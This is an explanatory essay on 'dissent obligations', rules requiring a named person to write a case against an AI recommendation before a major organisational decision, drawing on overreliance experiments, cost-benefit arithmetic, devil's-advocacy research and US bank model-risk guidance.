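# Required dissent on major AI-informed decisions: how to design it, carry it out and judge whether it works

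## What a dissent obligation is and why AI advice may call for one

A dissent obligation is a rule that a named person must make the case against an AI recommendation before an organisation makes a major decision informed by it. The rule applies to AI-informed decisions, which people make after an AI system has recommended, ranked, forecast or analysed the options. Examples include a hospital board choosing a site with the help of a demand forecast and a bank deciding on a large credit line after reading a model's assessment. The person with this duty for a given decision is the dissenter, the person who makes the decision is the decision owner, and the written case against the recommendation is the dissent memo.

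The rule has five parts:

- A trigger, fixed in advance, which settles what decisions fall under the rule. Nobody then has to judge in the middle of a meeting whether an objection would be welcome.
- A named dissenter, who owes the memo. A general invitation to speak up leaves everyone free to assume that somebody else will.
- Three questions for the memo to answer. In what specific ways could following the recommendation lead to a bad result (its failure modes)? Whose perspective is missing? Which assumptions are fragile, and would change the decision if they failed?
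- A duty to reply. The decision owner answers each point in writing before acting, and is free to disagree.
- A record, which keeps memo, reply and decision together so that a later reader can compare them with what happened.

In an invented case, a regional ambulance service must close one of its five stations. A forecasting system has compared them and recommends closing Milldale because this would lengthen the average response time by 40 seconds, less than closing any other station. Six managers have read the system's two-page explanation and find it clear. Without a dissent obligation, they would spend ten minutes on the decision at their meeting.

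With a dissent obligation, a fleet manager from another district sends round a page of objections two days before the meeting, raising three points that the two pages left out. She writes that the forecast rests on three years of call data, all from when the bridge east of Milldale was open, but the council will shut it for repairs from March to October. Nobody has spoken to the three care homes on the far bank. The 40-second figure holds only if the next station keeps its second night crew, whose funding runs out in June. The chief executive, who owns the decision, replies to each point. Milldale will still close, but he postpones the closure until the bridge reopens and sends someone to the care homes. He rejects the point about the night crew because the board extended its funding last week, and he attaches the minute.

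### A new name among older practices

"Dissent obligation" is not an established term, and no recognised standard appears to define it, but similar rules exist under other names. *Dissent is a Feature*, a Field Notes guide for project teams written from a practitioner's perspective, describes a rotating role called the "mandatory challenger". The challenger argues against the proposed direction even when they privately agree with it, identifies the weakest assumptions, offers at least one credible alternative and describes how the plan would fail. A register then records each objection, its resolution, the reason for overruling it and the conditions under which the team should reconsider it. This approach overlaps heavily with the five parts, but the guide offers advice and no data on results. No published trial seems to have tested the full three-question duty on AI-informed decisions, so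 the case for it has to rest on studies of its parts and of the problem it is meant to solve.

A dissent obligation differs from a veto because the dissenter cannot block the decision. Once the decision owner has answered, the decision may go ahead unchanged, and responsibility for it stays with one person. The obligation is even less like whistleblowing, in which someone reports suspected wrongdoing, usually on their own initiative and often at personal risk. A dissenter submits a memo on a schedule, through the ordinary reporting line, and accuses nobody. In technical red teaming, testers attack an AI system to find out how it breaks, but they do not examine the decision. The ambulance service's forecaster could have passed every such test, and its recommendation would still have failed to account for the bridge.

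Many organisations already require a human sign-off, which they may mistake for a dissent obligation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three usual roles for the human: in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). None of these roles obliges the person to look for a reason against the recommendation. It also recounts a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithmic risk score. Although the participants made every decision themselves, the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number. Sign-offs can also become an empty routine, as can dissent memos.

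### Overreliance and underreliance

People can err by following AI advice when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured these errors and distinguished them from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them. People need to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, which the literature calls appropriate reliance.

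How often people agree with an AI reveals little about how well they tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Suppose it makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, and 80 are right. One manager follows those 80 and rejects the other 20, so all 100 decisions are right. Another follows 60 of the right ones and all 20 of the wrong ones, so only 60 decisions are right. Both agreed with the AI 80 times, so an organisation that tracks only its override rate (how often people record a decision to go against a recommendation) could not distinguish between them.

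A dissent obligation is meant to reduce overreliance on AI advice, but it could easily increase underreliance. Research on other remedies should make a designer cautious. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which interventions improved appropriate reliance, five in which they worsened it and six in which they had no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they are weak evidence of how a board or a credit committee behaves.

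### What written reasons do to the reader

Current AI systems usually supply an argument along with the recommendation. The most directly relevant field experiment casts doubt on whether this helps readers by letting them check the reasons.

For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. They took 48 early-stage innovations at random from the 531 entries to a health equity challenge and asked 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners, mostly students) to pass or reject them. Evaluators worked alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each person took part in two of these three conditions, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per entry. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

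| | Human only | AI, no reasons | AI with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended rejecting | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Share of entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Most of the shift toward the AI's view came from seeing its recommendation alone. Adding written reasons raised overall agreement by only two percentage points, which anyone citing this experiment as proof that explanations cause deference should mention. The reasons had an effect only when the AI rejected an entry on subjective grounds, such as whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Evaluators working alone passed 76% of the entries that the AI would have rejected on such grounds. They became 20.3 percentage points more likely to reject these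 entries when they saw the recommendation alone and 31.8 points more likely when they also saw the reasons, a statistically significant difference. When the AI's objection was factual, such as the lack of a prototype, the reasons did not increase the effect, which was 22.9 points without them and 19.6 with them. Experts were no less swayed than students by the subjective rejections.

That pattern matters for major decisions, which tend to turn on judgment once the checkable facts are in.

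More agreement with the AI would be fine if the AI was right, but accounts of the experiment differ on whether it was. In the 2025 paper, evaluators who saw only the recommendation picked entries that outside judges rated higher than those picked by either of the other groups. According to the abstract of the team's conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both AI conditions beat the human-only one. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a more recent version in which only the bare recommendation improved quality, while written reasons led evaluators to reject substantially more good ideas. In all three accounts, adding reasons to the recommendation increased compliance but did not improve choices.

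Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when the AI wrongly recommended rejecting a strong entry, evaluators overrode it about 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, and about 40% if they also read its reasons. Overreliance on those entries therefore rose from about 20% to about 60%. Ayoubi was giving rounded figures in speech, and they rest on few entries. The AI rejected 28 of the 48 entries, and only some of those rejections were mistakes. A rejection counted as wrong if it disagreed with an expert panel, since nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed.

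The researchers think evaluators relied on the AI's written rationale instead of checking the application themselves. Their data on mouse clicks partly fit this. When the AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds without giving reasons, evaluators who clicked around the application more were more likely to reject it, as if they had looked for the fault themselves. The researchers think a ready-made rationale removed the need to look. But when the AI gave reasons for a factual rejection, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it. Clicks are a crude measure of thought, and the people who clicked more may have differed in other ways. In interviews afterwards, several evaluators asked for a chance to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

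An online experiment had similar results and cleaner measures, because its questions had known answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged from short profiles whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with an explanation, which the researchers had the model write in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions, but people followed the AI more often when the prediction came with a neutral explanation. An exploratory analysis traced much of this increase to predictions that were wrong. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but statistically weaker effect. With extremely persuasive ones, reliance tapered off and people took longer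 to answer, perhaps because they found the text unconvincing.

So an organisation probably can't solve the problem by asking its supplier for a drier tone. The neutral text was enough.

Both experiments show that a one-sided argument can persuade readers even when it is wrong. Neither included a text arguing the other side, so the idea that a competing argument would restore some of the checking is only an inference, though a reasonable one. Both tasks also took far less time and effort than a decision that a board spends weeks on. The effects are unlikely to be the same size for such a board, though they may be in the same direction.

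### Groups, and people with little reason to look

Major decisions usually pass through a committee, but having several readers does not necessarily prevent over-reliance on AI. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study led by Chiang, which found that groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did. Chiang, Lu and colleagues suggest that some members take the recommendation as their reference point while others follow the crowd or avoid a clash. This resembles groupthink, in which a group quickly reaches a consensus because its members want to conform. Such groups often decide badly when nobody presents an opposing view.

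An AI recommendation that arrives before the meeting gives the group something to converge on before anyone has spoken. A memo that arrives at the same time gives it a second thing to discuss, and the member who wrote it has broken no ranks by doing so. (People may still discount objections that they know to be part of a role. Software can write objections too, which is what Chiang and colleagues went on to test.)

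Incentives are a separate reason for making the duty formal. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on AI tools that fail rarely but unpredictably. As these tools improve, an organisation may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them. A reviewer who has read 200 sound recommendations in a row expects to gain little from reading the next one closely.

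People may also avoid learning what is wrong with an AI's advice. In the experiments of *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans and could consult an AI's predictions of default. Explanations sometimes revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, and participants who saw this overrode the profit-maximising recommendation more often. But when their own bonus depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. Whether explanations make people more compliant therefore depends on what they reveal. The results also suggest that an organisation should not rely on the person who gains from a recommendation to look for its flaws.

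### When the AI is right

The serious objection to requiring dissent is that the AI may be the better judge, in which case every successful dissent makes the decision worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* uses the example of a radiologist who sees nothing in a mammogram where a system more accurate than most experienced doctors has flagged a tumour. It argues that the human need to contribute gets in the way of a system that would have done better alone. People can also override more often without overriding more accurately. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant features, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate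 than the others.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding the objection is. Suppose that the decision owner would otherwise always follow the AI, that there are two options, and that the AI is right with probability *p*. Let *c* be the chance that a dissent memo overturns a wrong recommendation and *f* the chance that it overturns a right one. The memos raise the number of correct decisions only if

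(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *f*

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, *c* has to be more than four times *f* for the memos to improve decisions overall. If memos overturn 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations in a hundred (*c* = 0.4) and 8 of the 80 right ones (*f* = 0.1), they correct as many decisions as they spoil. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, *c* has to be more than 19 times *f*, and memos of the same quality would correct 2 decisions in a hundred and spoil between 9 and 10. On these numbers, requiring an objection to every routine recommendation from a good system would make the organisation's decisions worse.

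The duty is easier to justify when following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does ten times as much harm, the required ratio at 95% accuracy falls from 19 to 1.9. This is often the case for decisions that are expensive and hard to undo, but for the radiologist's patient, rejecting correct advice is the more harmful error. Nobody has measured *c* and *f* for a real dissent obligation, so an organisation has to estimate them from its own record. The formula also assumes that every memo argues for reversal. It leaves out the benefit of a memo that changes the date or conditions of a decision, as the ambulance service's did, and the hours spent writing and answering the memo.

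## Which decisions should require dissent, and at what point

An organisation needs a rule for choosing which AI-informed decisions require dissent, since contesting them all could do more harm than good. It could require dissent when a decision is hard to reverse, could cause large losses or affects many people. It could also require dissent when the case differs greatly from the AI's data or when the AI heavily shaped the options. No published experiment seems to compare triggers for dissent, so the argument for each of these rests on reasoning and practitioners' advice.

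### The stakes

People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a trade-press article about overriding AI, advises organisations to sort decisions by reversibility before assigning anyone to them. It borrows Amazon's distinction between one-way doors (decisions that are hard to reverse) and two-way doors (those that are easy to reverse). It recommends scrutiny and a slower process for one-way doors, even if the decision looks routine.

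A manager can usually apply this test before anyone has estimated what the decision is worth. The answer may depend on how the organisation carries out the decision, though, and making a decision easy to reverse sometimes takes less effort than arguing about it. For example, the ambulance service could close Milldale for three months and reopen it if response times got worse, instead of selling the building.

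Reversibility matters mainly because it limits the loss. If managers would notice a bad contract within a month and could leave it for $20,000, the organization stands to lose a month's damage plus $20,000, however large the contract is. That possible loss, rather than the budget, should be compared with the threshold for requiring dissent. Linked decisions should count as one, because otherwise a manager could avoid the requirement by splitting a $900,000 purchase into five smaller ones.

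A threshold based on money misses harm to people whom the organisation would never have to compensate, so the number of people affected needs its own threshold. If a lender uses an AI to screen 10,000 applications, no single screening decision deserves a memo, but the decision to adopt the screening rule does. The harm can also spread beyond one organisation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that when many organisations use the same system, its flaws can cause failures in all of them.

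### The AI's part in the decision

A recommendation is more likely to be wrong when the case is novel, as with the forecaster whose data all came from years when the bridge was open. Readers are unlikely to notice this from the text. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the versatility of large language models can make them seem competent at everything, which hides their weak areas. It is safer to ask whoever runs the system which dates, places and kinds of case its data or tests cover, and to treat anything outside them as novel.

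The AI's influence on the options is easier to overlook. Anyone can question an AI's ranking of three sites that managers picked, but if the AI picks the three from a list of 200, the papers won't mention a good site that it dropped. People Managing People's highest category of ambiguity covers any workflow in which someone gives a system a goal and leaves it to determine the criteria.

The article's evidence comes from an experiment led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. When people reported for themselves, 95% were honest. Those who wrote explicit rules for a machine asked it for honest reports about 75% of the time, compared with 12% of the time for those who only set a dial between accuracy and profit. The experiment measured people's honesty, not the AI's accuracy, but it suggests that a vague goal lets a manager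 get a result without stating a criterion they would have to defend.

Agreement among several AI outputs is a poor reason to exempt a decision from required dissent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that agreement between the two assessments was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When people could see that the assessments agreed, they overrode only 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the assessments. Agreement may be more informative in practice, but both assessments came from the same model, which can make the same mistake in both.

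### When the duty pays

The expected gain from requiring dissent on a decision is

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* − *c*

This adds money to the earlier inequality and changes some of the letters. Now *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that dissent overturns a wrong recommendation, and *c* is the cost of writing and answering the dissent. *L* is the loss avoided when dissent overturns a wrong recommendation, and *G* is the value forgone when it overturns a right one. As before, *f* is the chance that dissent overturns a right recommendation, and the decision owner would have followed the AI without the dissent.

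Suppose that *p* is 0.10, *d* is 0.30, *f* is 0.05 and the full process costs $10,000. These inputs are illustrative, not measured.

| | Large decision | Small decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a wrong recommendation stands (*L*) | $5,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Value forgone if a right one falls (*G*) | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss avoided | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Expected value forgone | $45,000 | $4,500 |
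| Cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected gain | $95,000 | $500 |

The small decision barely breaks even. The large one gains $95,000, but it would lose $5,000 if *d* were 0.10 instead of 0.30, or $4,000 if *f* were 0.16 instead of 0.05.

*d* and *f* are the hardest inputs to estimate, because the organisation rarely learns how a recommendation would have turned out once someone has overturned it. The cost can be estimated from timesheets, and *L* and *G* from the business case, after correcting for its optimism. An AI's record gives a usable *p* for familiar decisions, but not for novel ones.

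The car-price experiment offers a rough check on *d* and *f*. Mishra and colleagues found that, across all conditions, people overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. With those rates as *d* and *f*, the large decision would lose $67,000, but it would gain $267,500 if the AI were wrong 25% of the time, as theirs was. The rates don't measure what a dissenter's written case would add, because they come from individuals overriding advice about car prices on their own. But they suggest that an *f* of 0.05 may be optimistic.

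An organisation might reasonably accept a small expected loss where a wrong decision could bankrupt it, much as it buys insurance.

### A two-tier rule

A cheaper kind of dissent can cover middling decisions. Suppose that a half-page note costs $1,000 and catches half as many wrong recommendations as a full memo (*d* = 0.15), while *f* stays at 0.05. If *G* is a fifth of *L*, as in both columns of the table, the note breaks even at a loss of about $167,000, and the full memo becomes the better choice above $600,000. With rounded figures, the rule could be:

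- Full dissent memo: the decision could lose $600,000 or more before anyone could reverse it, or could seriously harm the health, home or income of 100 or more people.
- Short note: the decision could lose $200,000 or more, or seriously harm 10 or more people. The dissenter answers the three questions in half a page and the decision owner replies to each answer in a sentence.
- One tier up: a decision that calls for a short note needs a full memo if the case lies outside the AI's data or the AI drew up the shortlist.
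- No required dissent: everything else.

Novel cases move up a step because *p* is higher. If *p* rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the full memo becomes the better choice at $200,000. Moving AI-made shortlists up a step is a judgment, as are the thresholds for people. An organisation should recalculate the money thresholds with its own figures.

Under this rule, closing Milldale needs a full memo, since slower ambulances could seriously harm more than 100 people. Buying new dispatch radios could lose the service $300,000, so it needs a short note, or a full memo if an AI chose the three models on the shortlist. A one-year uniform contract that could lose $50,000 needs neither a note nor a memo.

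For decisions exempt from required dissent, a standing warning on the AI's output takes almost no effort to add. Vicente and Matute (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 2026) found in three experiments set in a medical context that such warnings reduced people's tendency to pick up the AI's biases.

### Before the AI's answer is seen

An organisation can ask for a human view before anyone sees the AI's answer, once it has a draft decision, or just before it commits to the decision. No experiment seems to compare all three, but several have tested parts of them.

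Each person writes down which option they would choose and why before opening the AI's recommendation, because early information tends to anchor judgment. This record is not yet dissent, since the person has not seen a recommendation to dissent from. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after a set of actual reviews. They estimated that the summary shifted attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it first, and by about 0.4 when they read it after the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Negative summaries had the largest effect when they came first, so it may be especially useful to record a view before reading advice to reject something.

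*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of having people decide before they see an AI's advice. It studied cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they accept advice. 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others, depending on their group, first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click to request the advice.

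When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing conditions followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 64% and 8% for those who saw the advice at once. That was a real improvement, but people without AI got 49% of the same questions right. Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The three forcing steps also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a pause.

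The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but users rated them as more complex and tended to like and trust least the designs that helped them perform better when the advice was wrong. On the full task, which also involved choosing a replacement, the benefit with wrong advice was significant only among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which examined 122 low-confidence items, one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points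 where it was wrong. The paper interprets this as overreliance, although people did not do measurably worse than without help.

Withholding only the AI's judgment may work better than withholding everything. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people who saw the evidence the AI had gathered, but not its judgment, did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. No other form of help it tested achieved both. A board could do the same by circulating the AI's source material first, collecting members' views and then releasing the AI's recommendation.

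Keeping both the first and final views in the decision file also makes it possible to count how often people switch to the AI's answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did this by having people predict, see AI advice and then give a final answer. People may defend a first view once they have written it down, which would raise *f*, so it makes sense to ask them to add what would change their mind.

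If the AI is going to generate the options, people have to write down their own views before it starts, such as their criteria and any options they already favour. They can then check what the AI left out.

### On a draft, or at the last minute

Dissenters should do most of their work at the draft stage, when there is a specific recommendation to challenge and it is still easy to change. The closest experiment gives only weak support for forcing people to question a draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. After a first assessment, one group had to name an assumption behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

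People who named assumptions accepted faulty drafts significantly less often than those who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly less often than those who got no question. The abstract recommends the assumptions question based on these comparisons. But in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. Asking both questions had no clear benefit, so adding required questions to a form will not necessarily catch more errors. These reviewers answered a prompt alone, and a dissenter with days to investigate might do better.

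A dissenter probably needs the underlying evidence more than another prompt. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people were given an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They overwhelmingly named the source documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. The documents were one click away on the same screen. In an earlier study the paper cites, people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. The draft should therefore come with the evidence attached.

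Just before commitment, the dissenter has the most complete facts but the least chance of changing the decision. By then, lawyers have drawn up the contract, managers have told staff and the decision owner may have promised a date. This makes a wrong recommendation harder to overturn, so *d* is likely to be lower. A full memo is probably a waste, but a short check is worthwhile because the facts may have changed since the draft.

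The ambulance service's memo came rather late. It left two days, which was enough for the chief executive to postpone the closure but not for anyone to speak to the care homes before he decided. For a decision due in four weeks, the managers could write down on the first day which station they would close, then open the forecast on the second. The fleet manager would get the draft and the call data at the end of the first week and send her memo at the end of the second. That would leave two weeks for visits and a reply, with a last check on the bridge and the night crew the day before the meeting.

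## Who should dissent, and how to protect them

The ambulance service could give the Milldale memo to a manager who already thinks the closure is a mistake, which is called authentic dissent. It could also choose a manager who has no opinion and would argue against the closure only because the role requires it, which is called assigned dissent or devil's advocacy. Experiments that compare the two directly favour authentic dissent. But an organisation can't always find someone who disagrees, and arguing in a laboratory group is very different from writing a memo after days of research.

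### What the experiments measured

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, a prominent critic of devil's advocacy, describes an experiment in which people faced either a real dissenter or a devil's advocate (*How to Make the Best Decisions*, Spirituality & Health, 2018, adapted from her book). Those who faced a real dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in support of what they already believed. If decision owners react the same way, a ritual objection could leave them more certain of a bad recommendation.

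One explanation is that people discount an objection when they suspect the speaker doesn't mean it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. The authentic minority did better than all three on the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with. Even the devil's advocate known to believe the argument did worse than someone who simply disagreed, which suggests that the label itself accounts for part of the difference.

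Both experiments studied what people thought of, while *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied what information people sought. Its participants were also closer to the people who sit on a board. They were 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies, working in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others they were split two to one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to seek information that supports the option they already prefer, and a real split in opinion prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence explained part of the effect, which makes sense because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to look for evidence against it.

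In this line of research, devil's advocacy reduced the bias, but by less than real disagreement did. Nemeth judged devil's advocacy more harshly, and some of the conflict probably comes from differences in what the studies measured. For example, a devil's advocate might get a group to request one more unwelcome report while its members privately rehearse their reasons for ignoring it.

None of these measures shows whether an organisation makes better decisions. Business Standard's *Book Extract*, on building contrarian teams, describes the evidence for devil's advocacy in small groups as mixed and concludes that an assigned advocate improves group performance far less than a genuine dissenter does. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, also finds that the evidence is mixed and depends heavily on context, and that less research has been done in organisations than in laboratories.

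### What an assigned role can still do

The usual argument for assigned dissent is that someone who has been told to object can raise an awkward fact without seeming disloyal. In theory, according to the Business Standard extract, a member whose job is to disclose contrary information should be less likely to withhold it. However, Varol (2018), a popular writer on decision-making, reports that group members rated devil's advocates and authentic dissenters about equally likeable. His account is brief and second-hand, and likeability ratings are weak evidence of who gets promoted. But if he is right, assigning someone to dissent won't protect them, and the organisation will need other protections.

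A better defence of assigned dissent is that without it there is often no dissent. Researchers can create real disagreement by putting people with different preferences in the same group, but a chief executive whose six managers all like the forecast can't do that within a few days.

Breaking a consensus may also help other people to speak. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. She attributes the majority's power to its unanimity, and says a single challenger frees others to speak even when the challenger is wrong. The jury figure doesn't prove this, because the first majority may often be right about the evidence. She was also arguing for true dissenters, so it is unclear whether an assigned memo has the same effect.

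Sincerity probably also matters less when the objection is a fact that others can check. If the fleet manager writes that the council will shut the bridge east of Milldale, anyone can ring the council to confirm it, whether or not she personally opposes the closure. But if she writes that local people will never forgive the service, the reader has to rely on her judgment and will want to know whether she means it.

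It seems best to look for someone who already has doubts, and to assign the role only when nobody does. An assigned dissenter should spend most of her time looking for facts that the recommendation left out. Unlike the "mandatory challenger" in the Field Notes guide, she shouldn't have to pretend to be convinced. In her memo, she can make the best available case and still mark each point as "I believe this" or "possible, but I'm not convinced". The decision owner may brush aside the points she isn't convinced of, but the duty to answer every point limits that risk, and the points she does believe should carry more weight.

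### Effective challenge in US banks

Banking regulators have spent years on a similar problem. In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, the US central bank and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and get it changed. The regulators named three conditions:

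- Competence. Challengers need the technical knowledge and modelling skill to carry out the analysis.
- Incentives. These are stronger when the challengers are separate from the people who built the model, and when pay and corporate culture support them.
- Influence. This comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the backing of senior management.

A dissenter can meet two of these conditions and still fail. A junior analyst may understand the forecast perfectly and have no reason to favor it, but if nobody above her reads the memo, the bridge won't be discussed. A respected director would get a hearing, but couldn't properly check the forecast without being able to read the call data.

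The regulators also explained why a bank shouldn't leave the job to the people who use a model. Users may not bother to challenge a model that barely affects their results, or may keep quiet because changing it would be expensive. They tend to examine only the parts that affect their own performance figures or pay, and are less likely to question a result that favours them. A sales director whose region gains from an AI's budget proposal is therefore a poor choice of dissenter, even if he knows the region well.

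On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge but lists its conditions as expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. It no longer mentions pay or corporate culture, although it does warn about conflicting incentives between the groups that develop and validate models. For validation, it treats the rigour of the review as more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation chart.

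The new guidance is also weaker and narrower. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced it to national banks, the guidance sets no enforceable standards and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it would apply to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to a chatbot's assessment of the same borrower.

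The OCC partly filled that gap on November 4, 2026, with an AI framework for bank examiners. The framework lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" as one of sixteen components that examiners may consider, and suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow (OCC, 2026). The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

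Effective challenge targets a model, whereas a dissenter challenges a particular decision that relies on one. A bank's validators might approve a property-price model for general use, but a dissenter might still object to using it for a town whose only large employer is about to leave. The validators' report is a good place for the dissenter to start.

### Finding someone who already has doubts

An organisation that records people's views before they open the AI's recommendation already has a list of candidates for dissenter. Suppose four of the six ambulance managers wrote that Milldale should close, one wrote Ashby Road and one wrote that no station should close. The chief executive can ask the last two to dissent.

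If every manager chose the same option, the person choosing a dissenter can ask each of them privately how likely the recommendation is to prove wrong. Someone who answers 35% when the others say 5% has a doubt worth developing. This borrows from the Delphi method, in which people give their opinions anonymously and independently before a group discussion. Collins recommends Delphi for bringing out doubts, and cites a review in which Delphi groups did better than a statistical combination of individual judgments in 12 of 14 studies. Those studies tested how well the groups performed, though, not whether the method finds good dissenters.

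If the memo's writer disagrees with the recommendation, whoever introduces the memo should say so and avoid calling her the devil's advocate. The 2001 experiment suggests that this title could lose some of the benefit of having found someone who really disagrees.

People who already doubt a decision sometimes have a personal reason to object. Milldale's station manager probably knows more than anyone about what the closure would do, but he may also lose his job. He should give evidence to the dissenter, who can check it and say where it came from, and someone other than the manager should sign the memo.

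A little training in AI doesn't necessarily make someone a better dissenter. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary by the social scientist Nelson Lim, cites a study of clinical decision support in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it most, while novices and experts had better-calibrated trust. This is only one study in one field, but it may be wiser to choose someone who knows ambulances well and can call on a specialist than someone who has just taken a half-day course in AI.

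The dissenter should finish the memo before discussing it with the group. Collins describes an experiment by Sniezek in which groups of five students forecast a shop's sales. When a group chose its best member to answer for everyone, its forecast error was 7.5% lower than the error of the members' average estimate. But the chosen members changed their estimates after the discussion, always toward the group's average, and finished with 8.5% more error than they had started with. In another method, everyone was asked to think of reasons the figure might be too high or too low. This cut error by only 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary discussion. The experiment used small groups of undergraduates and a single task, but the results give some reason to name one dissenter and preserve the draft that person wrote before the meeting.

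### Rotation, outsiders and pairs

When the organisation has to assign the role, rotation stops one person from becoming the colleague who always objects. It also spreads the work, and people who have written a dissent memo may read the next one more sympathetically. None of the experiments above tested rotation. Its obvious weakness is that it can pick someone who lacks the relevant expertise. For example, a rota of all 400 employees would sometimes assign a payroll clerk to dissent on a property deal.

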